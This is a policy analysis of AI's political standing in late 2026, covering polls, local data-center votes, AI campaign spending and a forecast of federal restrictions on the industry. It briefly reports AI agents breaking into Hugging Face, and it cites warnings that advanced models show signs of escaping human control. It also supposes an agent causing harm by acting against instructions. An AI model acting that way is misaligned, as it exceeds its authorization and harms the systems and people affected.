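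On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on that risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

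Chinese companies have reason to take such an essay seriously, since the 2021 limits on online games followed a newspaper's attack, but many official warnings lead to nothing. The essay also discusses global governance, so it may be aimed at foreign governments as much as at Chinese companies. It counts as criticism at most on the turning scale, and a faster law could tighten the existing conditions or simply gather them in one place.

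## AI in public opinion, elections and data center votes

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax. Seven weeks later, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and much of the internet. They almost always sided against the industry, although very few Americans named AI as their main reason for choosing a candidate that day.

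### Concern about AI since 2022

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The figures come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Adults under 30 who are more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
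| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as chatbots became popular, and has barely moved since, except among adults under 30. They were the least worried age group until 2025 and are now more worried than people aged 50 to 64. Pew carried out the latest survey in late June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, so it does not reflect reactions to either event.

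Answers to questions about harm have changed more. Nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier but roughly the same as the 40 percent who said so in 2023, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that a growing number of people expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)).

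Republicans and Democrats are about equally uneasy about AI. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). But in September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that summer, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans, the president's own party, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

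### Other countries

Unease about AI is common in rich countries and much less common in several developing ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) reports that 45 percent of British adults see AI as a risk to society and 16 percent see it as an opportunity, while 76 percent of people in India, 79 percent in Nigeria and 68 percent in China trust it. The institute wants governments to embrace AI and has received large donations from Larry Ellison, the founder of the data center company Oracle, but its British figures are unfavorable to the industry.

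Abroad, limits on the electricity grid around Dublin also held up new data center connections for several years. The institute argues that such pauses treat the symptoms of public worry, and compares them to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

### Why data centers became the target

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026, but polls are hard to compare because the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. In March, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. Annenberg found 49 percent opposed in a survey that ended the same month. Annenberg let people answer "neither", which probably explains much of the gap.

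Annenberg's surveys are a better guide to change because they repeated the question, and they show people turning against data centers much faster than against AI. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in the survey that ended in March to 61 percent in the one that ended in July, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). The share who thought the government had done too little about AI went from 65 to 68 percent, a change small enough to be chance.

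Gallup also asked about nuclear plants in March, and 53 percent opposed having one in their area, a smaller share than opposed a data center.

Electricity bills are the main complaint about data centers. When a utility builds power plants and lines to serve one, state regulators usually decide how much of the cost households pay. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the center added $5 to their monthly bill and to 12 percent if it added $50.

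Water matters most in dry places. Clayton Tucker, whom Texans elected agriculture commissioner in November, campaigned among ranchers who feared for their supplies. Data centers also look like a bad deal because they cover hundreds of acres and need few workers once they are running, and some states exempt them from sales tax. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, in which people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When told that the centers also support GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

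Data centers also gave critics of AI a way to act through local government. A town council can refuse to rezone land for a data center, and in many places residents can force a vote on the council's decision, whereas towns have no vote on how a company trains a model. Opposition to nuclear power began locally in the same way.

Lundry (2026) argues in *Data Center Doldrums* that voters' anger at data centers was really about the cost of living, and that a data center was the one part of it they could see and reject. In one poll that Lundry cites, 23 percent said their biggest worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, and 15 percent said it was harm from AI. But the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers. Both explanations are plausible. Companies could satisfy people who object to their bills by paying for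 the power, but that would do little for people who fear losing their jobs.

### Pauses and bans before the election

More than 530 American counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data center construction by September 2026, according to figures from the research service Heatmap Pro in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). That is roughly 2 percent of the total, though most of the others have probably never received a proposal. The count includes mild limits as well as bans.

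State governments were slower to act and sometimes disagreed with their towns. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports that more than a dozen Michigan municipalities and counties had passed temporary bans on data centers while Governor Gretchen Whitmer supported construction. Then New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new facilities, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, froze several pending projects until an audit. Trump publicly criticized communities that rejected data centers.

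### Forty of 41

Press reports gave different totals for the local data center votes on November 3, including 43 to 1, 40 of 41 and 46 of 47. The best record is a list of the measures by type from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, published three days after the vote in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Of the 41 measures it lists, 40 went against data centers.

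| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large centers only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a public vote on projects or a financial guarantee | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected a rezoning, land use or agreement with a developer | 6 |
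| Rejected a review requirement, the industry's one win | 1 |

The count of 46 of 47 comes from Lundry's tracker. It lists seven moratoriums and pauses in Maine, while Ballotpedia lists three, which probably accounts for most of the tracker's six extra measures. The two sources give essentially the same result, since both show Harwood, North Dakota, where about 430 people voted, as the only exception.

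Most of the votes were decided by wide margins. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 73 percent of roughly 260,000 ballots. It did best on measures about a specific project, where it averaged 79 percent, compared with 51 percent on procedural measures that didn't mention data centers. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents overturned the rezoning of about 546 acres with around 80 percent of the vote, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

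These results are weaker evidence of national opinion than the score suggests. Measures reach the ballot mainly where people are already fighting over a project, and 260,000 votes are a tiny share of those cast in a national election. Nine of the 40 measures were advisory. The exit polls are better evidence of how widespread the opposition is. In the CBS News exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 62 percent of Republicans.

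Voters had also favored limits in all six local measures earlier in 2026. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two more in December, and Mandan, North Dakota, on one.

### Candidates run against data centers

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress and governor, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

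Ohio had 21 of the 41 local measures. In an October poll there, 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won back a Senate seat there, ran ads calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Abbott after promising to halt new approvals, although Abbott had already frozen some projects.

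Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, recorded the positions of the 34 candidates for governor whose victories the Associated Press had called. It found that 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The 32 include supporters of anything from disclosure rules to bans, so the 12 are a better measure of hostility.

Some of the pressure came from Republicans. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, opposed any moratorium but supported one after the Republican candidate took a stricter position and attacked him. A super PAC backed by Trump, a campaign group that can raise unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates, attacked Democrats over their links to data centers. Parties were competing to be harsher, as in Australia, but over state rules on data centers.

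### What the AI campaign groups bought

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The total is $79 million across 68 House and Senate races according to a different tracker, used in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Campaigns spent about five times either amount on television advertisements that mentioned data centers.

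| Group | Main backers | Aim | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law overriding the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for leading AI developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All of their targets lost |

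Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The group spent most of its general election money on safe seats and had just over $20 million left at the end. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

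The largest fight between the two sides came in June, in a Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

There is little evidence that the money changed many results. Democrats did very well almost everywhere, and Public First's mixed record is what the national swing alone would have produced. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim 11 successes out of 11 between them, but both targeted Husted, so only ten politicians lost. Nine of those were Republicans, in a terrible year for their party. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so his defeat is harder to attribute to the swing.

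### Did AI decide any races?

Poll results on AI depend largely on how pollsters ask. The figures below come from *Was this the AI election?* (Mills, Lundry and Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a pre-election analysis in the newsletter Transformer.

| Survey | What voters answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centers were the most important issue, in their own words | under 0.5% |
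| Cygnal, after the vote | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI was the country's most important problem | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) bases the claim in its title on exit polls in which a majority called data centers important. But in the NBC poll, 90 percent said the same of government corruption and 89 percent of the cost of living. Respondents could call many issues a major factor because they did not have to choose between them.

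TrueDot.ai tested the effect of question wording in a survey that OpenAI paid for. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. The wording alone caused the 24-point difference. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random split makes the comparison credible.

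The Associated Press concluded that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But Chow (2026), in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers helped shape key races. The evidence better supports the AP and Hashim. The national swing was so large that data centers alone probably did not decide even a hard-fought race such as Ohio's, which Brown won by about five points.

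But an issue can matter without deciding a race. In the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI still ranked above crime and gun policy. The Democrats' campaign committee included AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key House races, which suggests it considers the issue useful to candidates. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics depends on intense minorities. Gun control and abortion have moved elections without being most voters' first concern. Only 1 percent of Cygnal's respondents had voted on AI, but respondents still listed AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, along with health insurers and drug companies.

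The winning Democrats have no common plan on AI either. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans in states as different as Maine and Texas, and *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) finds no single Democratic mandate on AI in the results.

### What companies and governors offered afterwards

OpenAI responded within two days. On November 5 it published new commitments to communities where it develops data centers and asked federal, state and local lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, agreed that developers had to build more trust, but warned that towns that refused projects would lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

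Crowley's plans are the most detailed of any governor-elect's. They include making developers disclose their water and energy use, requiring community support before a project goes ahead, and protecting households and taxpayers from its energy costs. Crowley also promised during the campaign to end Wisconsin's sales tax exemption for data centers. These measures would raise the industry's costs but not stop it.

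Goldman Sachs told investors after the vote that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity, according to Hashim. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) summarizes a less alarmed view from Politico, which thought the results were unlikely to halt construction but could make it more expensive, and that companies could move to states with fewer restrictions. A national moratorium would remove that option. On November 11, Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support one.

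Most new governors take office in January 2027, so by early December these were still plans. Crowley can end the tax exemption without Republican votes because Wisconsin's Democrats also won both chambers of the legislature. In Texas, Hinojosa will have a Democratic House but a Republican Senate, so a lasting halt would need some Republican support. Abbott's freeze showed, however, that a governor can delay at least some projects alone.

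## Will governments turn against AI, and when

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, and President Trump can veto one until January 2029. Whether Washington turns against AI before then depends partly on which earlier industry AI most resembles. Its data centers provoke local fights, as nuclear plants did. Its chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, as social media does. Its federal support depends mostly on executive orders, as crypto's did in January 2025.

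### Why AI may keep its favor

Supporters of AI point first to rivalry with China. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that this competition will intensify as militaries and intelligence agencies use AI to find weaknesses in enemy systems and plan operations. Officials who believe this will hesitate to slow American companies.

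Rivalry with foreign powers has protected military technology better than it has protected companies. Competition from the Concorde did not save the American supersonic airliner. In 1974 Congress abolished the agency that sponsored civilian reactors but kept paying for nuclear weapons. In 2022 American chipmakers lost some of their best customers because of US rivalry with China.

Congress was investigating whether Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, had complied with export controls when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, 2026. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists several Republicans who questioned the decision, including Senators John Curtis and Tom Cotton, although Trump had pushed for it. At a Senate hearing in early December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to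 China.

A second argument is that the economy depends on AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4 percent of the American economy, accounted for 92 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow. Governments have been slow to turn against economically important industries before. Tobacco kept its price support for decades partly because hundreds of thousands of farms grew it. But China's leaders let their internet companies lose most of their market value, and eased off only when the whole economy weakened.

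Finally, the government is a customer. Officials kept seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was trying to shut the company out of defense work. This suggests agencies will protect their own access to AI, but not that they will protect every company or AI sales to the public. The Navy's demand for asbestos, for example, did not prevent the 1989 ban.

### Why AI may lose it

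Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails. Such opinions may do little to turn the government against AI. Most Americans have thought social media bad for the country for at least six years, yet the national government has not turned against it.

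The local costs are a bigger threat, because people who object to a data center can act to stop it. Opposition to nuclear power also began at single sites, but more than a decade passed between the Bodega Bay protests and the 1974 act. AI's opponents have moved faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* reports that opponents disrupted more projects in the second quarter of 2025 than in the previous two years.

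AI can also do harm quickly and in ways that investigators can date. Cigarettes took decades to kill people, whereas an AI agent can break into a computer system quickly and leave records of it. The second clock ran for 54 years with tobacco and 13 with opioids. For AI it could reasonably start in April 2026, when Mythos alarmed officials, or in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two months after Mythos alarmed officials, the government blocked two of Anthropic's products.

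The AI industry's leaders are asking for rules, which hardly happened before the earlier turns, but this is a less reliable sign that governments will turn than it looks. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and told it in May 2025 that none was needed. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. Crypto companies asked for a law too, and the one they got in 2025 helped them. Requests from companies make a law more likely, but they also make it more likely to be mild.

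In May 2025, when the AI industry's influence in Washington was near its height, the Brookings article predicted a backlash, and it was right about voters. It based the prediction on a "common reform cycle", seen with cars, television and the internet, in which the public demands action as a technology's problems accumulate. But the internet's legal shield has lasted since 1996. The cycle describes how pressure builds and is little help in predicting whether governments will give in to it.

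### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a government's power over a company can grow with time. A mining company that is deciding where to invest can take its money elsewhere, so governments offer low taxes and generous terms. The company cannot move a mine once it is built, so the government no longer needs to attract the company and demands more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. In 1971, Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalize copper mines that American companies had developed over decades.

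American states treated data centers much as the governments Vernon described treated mines. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* describes a secretive contest for sites among states and towns that weakens their bargaining position. Some of the resulting terms were generous. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, reports in *The Problem of Data Centers* that Crook County, Oregon, gave up $29 million in property tax in 2024, while Meta, which has a data center there, donated about $2 million to the county's schools over a decade.

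Many states now want better terms, as Vernon would have expected. Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives for data centers, and lawmakers in at least 28 of them have introduced bills to amend or tighten those incentives, according to *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* in Issues in Science and Technology. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, took AI data centers off the state's fast track for permits and required local approval and enforceable promises on power and water, according to Fortune (2026). The White House drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating their power, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

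The theory fits less well in three respects:

- Much of the money in an AI data center goes into chips, which owners replace every few years. A state that raises taxes sharply may keep the building and lose the next set of chips.
- Some places come to depend on the industry. Data centers now supply most of the tax revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, and its residential property tax rate has fallen 30 percent in a decade, according to Progress and Poverty's *Don't reject data centers*.
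- Vernon assumed a government that wanted the investment. Residents who do not want a data center have the most power before construction, when they can still refuse it.

The obsolescing bargain therefore makes higher taxes and electricity charges likely for existing data centers, but gives little reason to expect them to close. Local governments may also struggle to enforce the concessions they have won. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* calls the enforcement terms in most local agreements theoretical so far.

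### What forecasters have predicted

Several websites collect predictions about AI policy. Metaculus combines the estimates of volunteers, Manifold uses play money, and Polymarket and Kalshi take bets in real money. The research organization RAND also runs a forecasting project.

These similar-sounding questions have different criteria. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* counted only a law with binding requirements specifically for AI. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* also counts an executive order. According to the copy of its rules in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the law or order must impose at least one new safety requirement on a private AI company. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* relays a Kalshi market that required a law limiting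 how companies make, train, use or trade products built on large language models. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* had similar terms.

Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* asked whether a federal law would at least partly override state AI laws. Two Metaculus questions extend further into the future. One asks whether a law, regulation or executive order will require safety checks on AI models, and is listed in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). The other is *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025).

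| Question | Chance and date of forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law regulating AI, before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 1%, final forecast | Did not happen |
| Federal AI regulation bill, before 2026 (Metaculus) | 5%, September 2025 | Did not happen |
| Federal override of state AI laws, by January 3, 2027 (Manifold) | 38%, November 2025; 24%, March 2026 | No such law |
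| AI safety law or executive order in 2026 (Metaculus) | 21%, July 2026 | Nothing that clearly qualifies |
| AI regulation law in 2026 (Kalshi, through Solflare) | 32%, March 2026 | No such law |
| AI safety law in 2026 (Polymarket) | 28%, May 2026 | No such law |
| Required safety checks, before January 20, 2029 (Metaculus) | 35%, September 2025 | Open |
| Government control of an American AI company or project, before 2029 (Metaculus) | 20%, November 2025 | Open |

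The RAND crowd did well, since RAND Forecasting Initiative shows that its forecast was already at 1 percent in June 2025. The forecasts of 24 to 38 percent for 2026 look too high so far, but they are not independent failures, because Congress's decision not to act settled most of them at once. An event with a 30 percent chance also fails to happen 70 percent of the time.

Voluntary deals seem to make binding ones less likely. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* attributes an 18-point fall in one market on May 6, 2026, to the testing agreements that Google, Microsoft and xAI had just signed. The order Trump issued in June was voluntary.

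A question can also exclude an event that most people would count. Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* reproduces a Polymarket question about a moratorium anywhere in the United States, but the question required a bill to become law. New York paused large data centers by executive order, which would not count. Neither would Maine's moratorium, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed because it did not exempt one popular project, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* explains.

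In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, forecasters gave an average chance of 28 percent, and subject experts 40 percent, that the US government would lead a project to build or acquire a very advanced AI system. They gave only a 4 percent chance that it would do so through a nationalized company. Government control would not necessarily mean that the government had turned against AI, because it could take over to develop AI faster, as it did with nuclear technology in 1946.

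Before the midterms, the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a federal override of state AI laws needs Democratic votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and judged that the effort would probably fail. Democrats will now control which bills reach a vote, and they are unlikely to give companies an override without binding federal rules in exchange. The law the industry wants most may therefore come as part of a national turn against AI.

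### Four outcomes

The forecast covers four separate outcomes, counted from December 2026:

- State-level turn: at least five states newly pause large data centers statewide or end a tax break for them. Such decisions do not count as a national turn.
- Binding federal restriction: a law, rule or order with penalties limits what AI developers as a group may build or sell, or where they may build data centers. Restrictions on one company and export controls on China do not count.
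- Loss of federal support: Washington withdraws a main part of the support it gives the industry as a whole, such as fast permits, federal land or government contracts.
- Ban: the federal government prohibits or phases out a main AI product already on sale. A temporary pause would count as a restriction.

### From the long-run rate to the signs

The estimates for the three federal outcomes start from the long-run record of eighteen industries. Serious losses of support, including restrictions, occurred at a rate of 2.8 percent a year, binding restrictions at 1.5 percent and bans at 0.4 percent.

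The nine warning signs can then be used to adjust those figures. Unfriendly hearings, for example, came before three of the five American turns and occurred in one of the six American industries without a turn. Dividing 3/5 by 1/6 gives a likelihood ratio of 3.6. The table groups related signs and gives each group's typical ratio, followed by the square root of that ratio, which is a discount for choosing the signs after the fact.

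| Signs | AI in December 2026 | Ratio | Ratio used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical press, unfriendly hearings, leaked documents, insiders | Present; senators questioned Huang harshly, and whistleblowers warn of losing control | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| State and local limits, attorney general suits | Present for data centers | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Hostile public opinion | Present | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Insurers withdrawing cover | Partly present; exclusions are spreading, with few claims behind them | 2.4 | 1.5, over five years only |
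| Parties competing to be harsher | Present in some states, not in Washington | None; it preceded no American turn | 1.0 |

The insurers' ratio applies only to the five-year forecast because insurers withdrew from earlier industries long before governments turned. Multiplying the ratios gives about 1.7 for one and two years and 2.5 for five. Applied to the odds, they produce these chances:

| Outcome | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
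|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of federal support | 5% | 9% | 27% |
| Binding federal restriction | 3% | 5% | 16% |
| Ban | 1% | 1% | 5% |

### What the earlier industries leave out

The estimate above uses only the historical record, and five American cases cannot show how much it matters that the government has already blocked two AI models, declared incident reporting mandatory and heard industry leaders ask for limits. As a second estimate, Metaculus forecast a 35 percent chance of required safety checks over about three years and four months from September 2025. If the chance is the same each month, that implies roughly 23 percent for the next two years.

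The forecast here is a 20 percent chance of a binding federal restriction within two years, much closer to the Metaculus forecast than to the historical figure. The midterms and the incidents of 2026 came after the Metaculus forecast and should raise the probability. But Trump's opposition has also hardened, which is a reason not to go above 20 percent.

Congress is probably not the quickest route to new AI rules. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) forecasts at least 54 Democratic senators and more than 250 Democrats in the House. With those majorities, ending a filibuster would require the votes of about six Republican senators. Overriding a veto would require about thirteen, plus up to 39 Republicans in the House. The administration could impose a rule alone, as it did in June, and is more likely to do so after an incident than after a hearing.

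The five-year figure depends on the 2028 election. Suppose each party has an even chance of winning the presidency, and that the chance of a binding restriction by the end of 2031 is 50 percent under a Democrat and 20 percent under a Republican. That gives a 35 percent chance for the years after 2028, or 48 percent in total when combined with the 20 percent chance before then. For loss of support, the same method uses 50 and 10 percent, because a new president can revoke executive orders on the first day. The total is then 38 percent.

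No long-run rate exists for the states, so their figure comes from a rough count. Twelve newly elected governors supported bans or moratoriums, and if a quarter of them impose one in 2027, that makes three states. Lawmakers in 28 states have proposed tightening tax breaks, and if a tenth of those states end one, that adds nearly three more. With about six states expected to act, the chance of at least five doing so would be roughly 70 percent if they decided independently. But some states are in both groups, and a single recession or court ruling could stop many of them, so 60 percent is a better estimate.

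| Outcome | By December 2027 | By December 2028 | By December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-level turn | 60% (40–75%) | 80% (60–90%) | 90% (80–97%) |
| Binding federal restriction | 10% (3–20%) | 20% (5–35%) | 48% (16–65%) |
| Loss of federal support | 6% (5–12%) | 12% (9–22%) | 38% (27–55%) |
| Ban | 1% (under 1–3%) | 2% (1–5%) | 8% (5–15%) |
| National turn: restriction, loss of support or both | 14% (5–25%) | 27% (10–45%) | 58% (30–75%) |

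The low ends of the ranges for a federal restriction, a loss of support and a ban roughly match estimates based only on history and the signs. The high ends reflect a judgment about how far the particular facts of AI could push the figures. On the central estimates, a national turn against AI is more likely than not within five years, and more than half of that probability falls after January 2029. A ban remains unlikely throughout because so many people use AI and governments have seldom banned the industries they championed.

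These numbers apply to the United States. China's leaders could turn against AI within days, with few of the nine signs appearing first. For any one foreign government, the record supports little more than a guess of a 1 to 5 percent chance a year.

### The calendar

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | The new Congress convenes | Democrats gain committee chairs and subpoenas |
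| January to June 2027 | Most state legislatures meet | Governors can seek lasting limits; the Texas session ends on May 31, and the next regular one is in 2029 |
| About February 12, 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end | Its advice will show whether the administration wants rules with penalties |
| July 14, 2027 | New York's pause reaches its one-year limit | The state must extend it, replace it or let it lapse |
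| Autumn 2027 and 2028 | Congress works on its yearly defense and spending bills | Trump would find these hard to veto |
| December 2027 | The European Union's delayed rules for most high-risk systems apply | Another delay would show that the industry still has influence there |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin | Candidates have a reason to outbid one another |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election | The winner can change executive policy from January 20, 2029 |

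Court rulings will also matter, though they follow no fixed schedule. The class action over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could show whether a developer is liable for what its agents do. The appeals against the Los Angeles verdict on Meta and YouTube will affect whether plaintiffs can challenge the design of a chatbot as they challenged the design of an app.

AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, describes plans for independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for AI companies and protection from electricity costs. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio wants to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one large data center bill.

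Electricity could become a bigger issue just as the presidential campaign begins. The organization that monitors the North American grid's reliability warned in 2026 that parts of the Midwest, Texas, the Pacific Northwest and the East Coast could be at high risk of shortages as soon as 2028 or 2029, according to Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line*. The organization named new data centers as the main reason for rising demand.

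### A serious incident

Break-ins by AI agents have so far led only to voluntary promises and a reporting requirement with no stated penalty. A serious incident here is one in which an AI system, or someone using one, kills dozens of people or shuts down an essential service across a large region for more than a day.

Opponents already have proposals, as opponents did in the countries where nuclear accidents changed policy, and the administration has shown that it can block a model within weeks. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

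A serious incident would raise the two-year chance of a binding restriction from 20 to about 48 percent. If such an incident has a one-in-four chance of happening in that period, the forecast without one is about 11 percent (0.25 × 48 plus 0.75 × 11 is roughly 20). If serious incidents are much more likely than that, the overall forecast should be higher too. If six months passed after an incident without a rule, the chance should return most of the way to its earlier level.

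The cause would matter as well. An attack by China using a Chinese model might lead Congress to give American companies more money. If an American company's agent caused the harm by acting against instructions, it would be much harder to argue for supporting the industry.

### A market fall

Shares in technology companies fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI and partly because they doubted spending on it would pay off. A further fall would affect the forecast in opposite ways.

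A downturn in the AI industry would weaken the claim that the economy depends on AI, and it would leave companies with less to spend on campaigns. But it would also lead companies to cancel some of the data centers that people are fighting over, and politicians worried about jobs rarely want new burdens on business. David Vogel's history of American business suggests that regulation spreads most easily when the economy is doing well.

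If AI shares lost half their value without a major fraud, the chance of a binding restriction within two years should fall slightly, from 20 to about 17 percent. The chance that the industry loses federal support should rise from 12 to about 15 percent, because Congress would be reluctant to spend public money on failing projects. A rescue would also be possible, especially for companies the military depends on.

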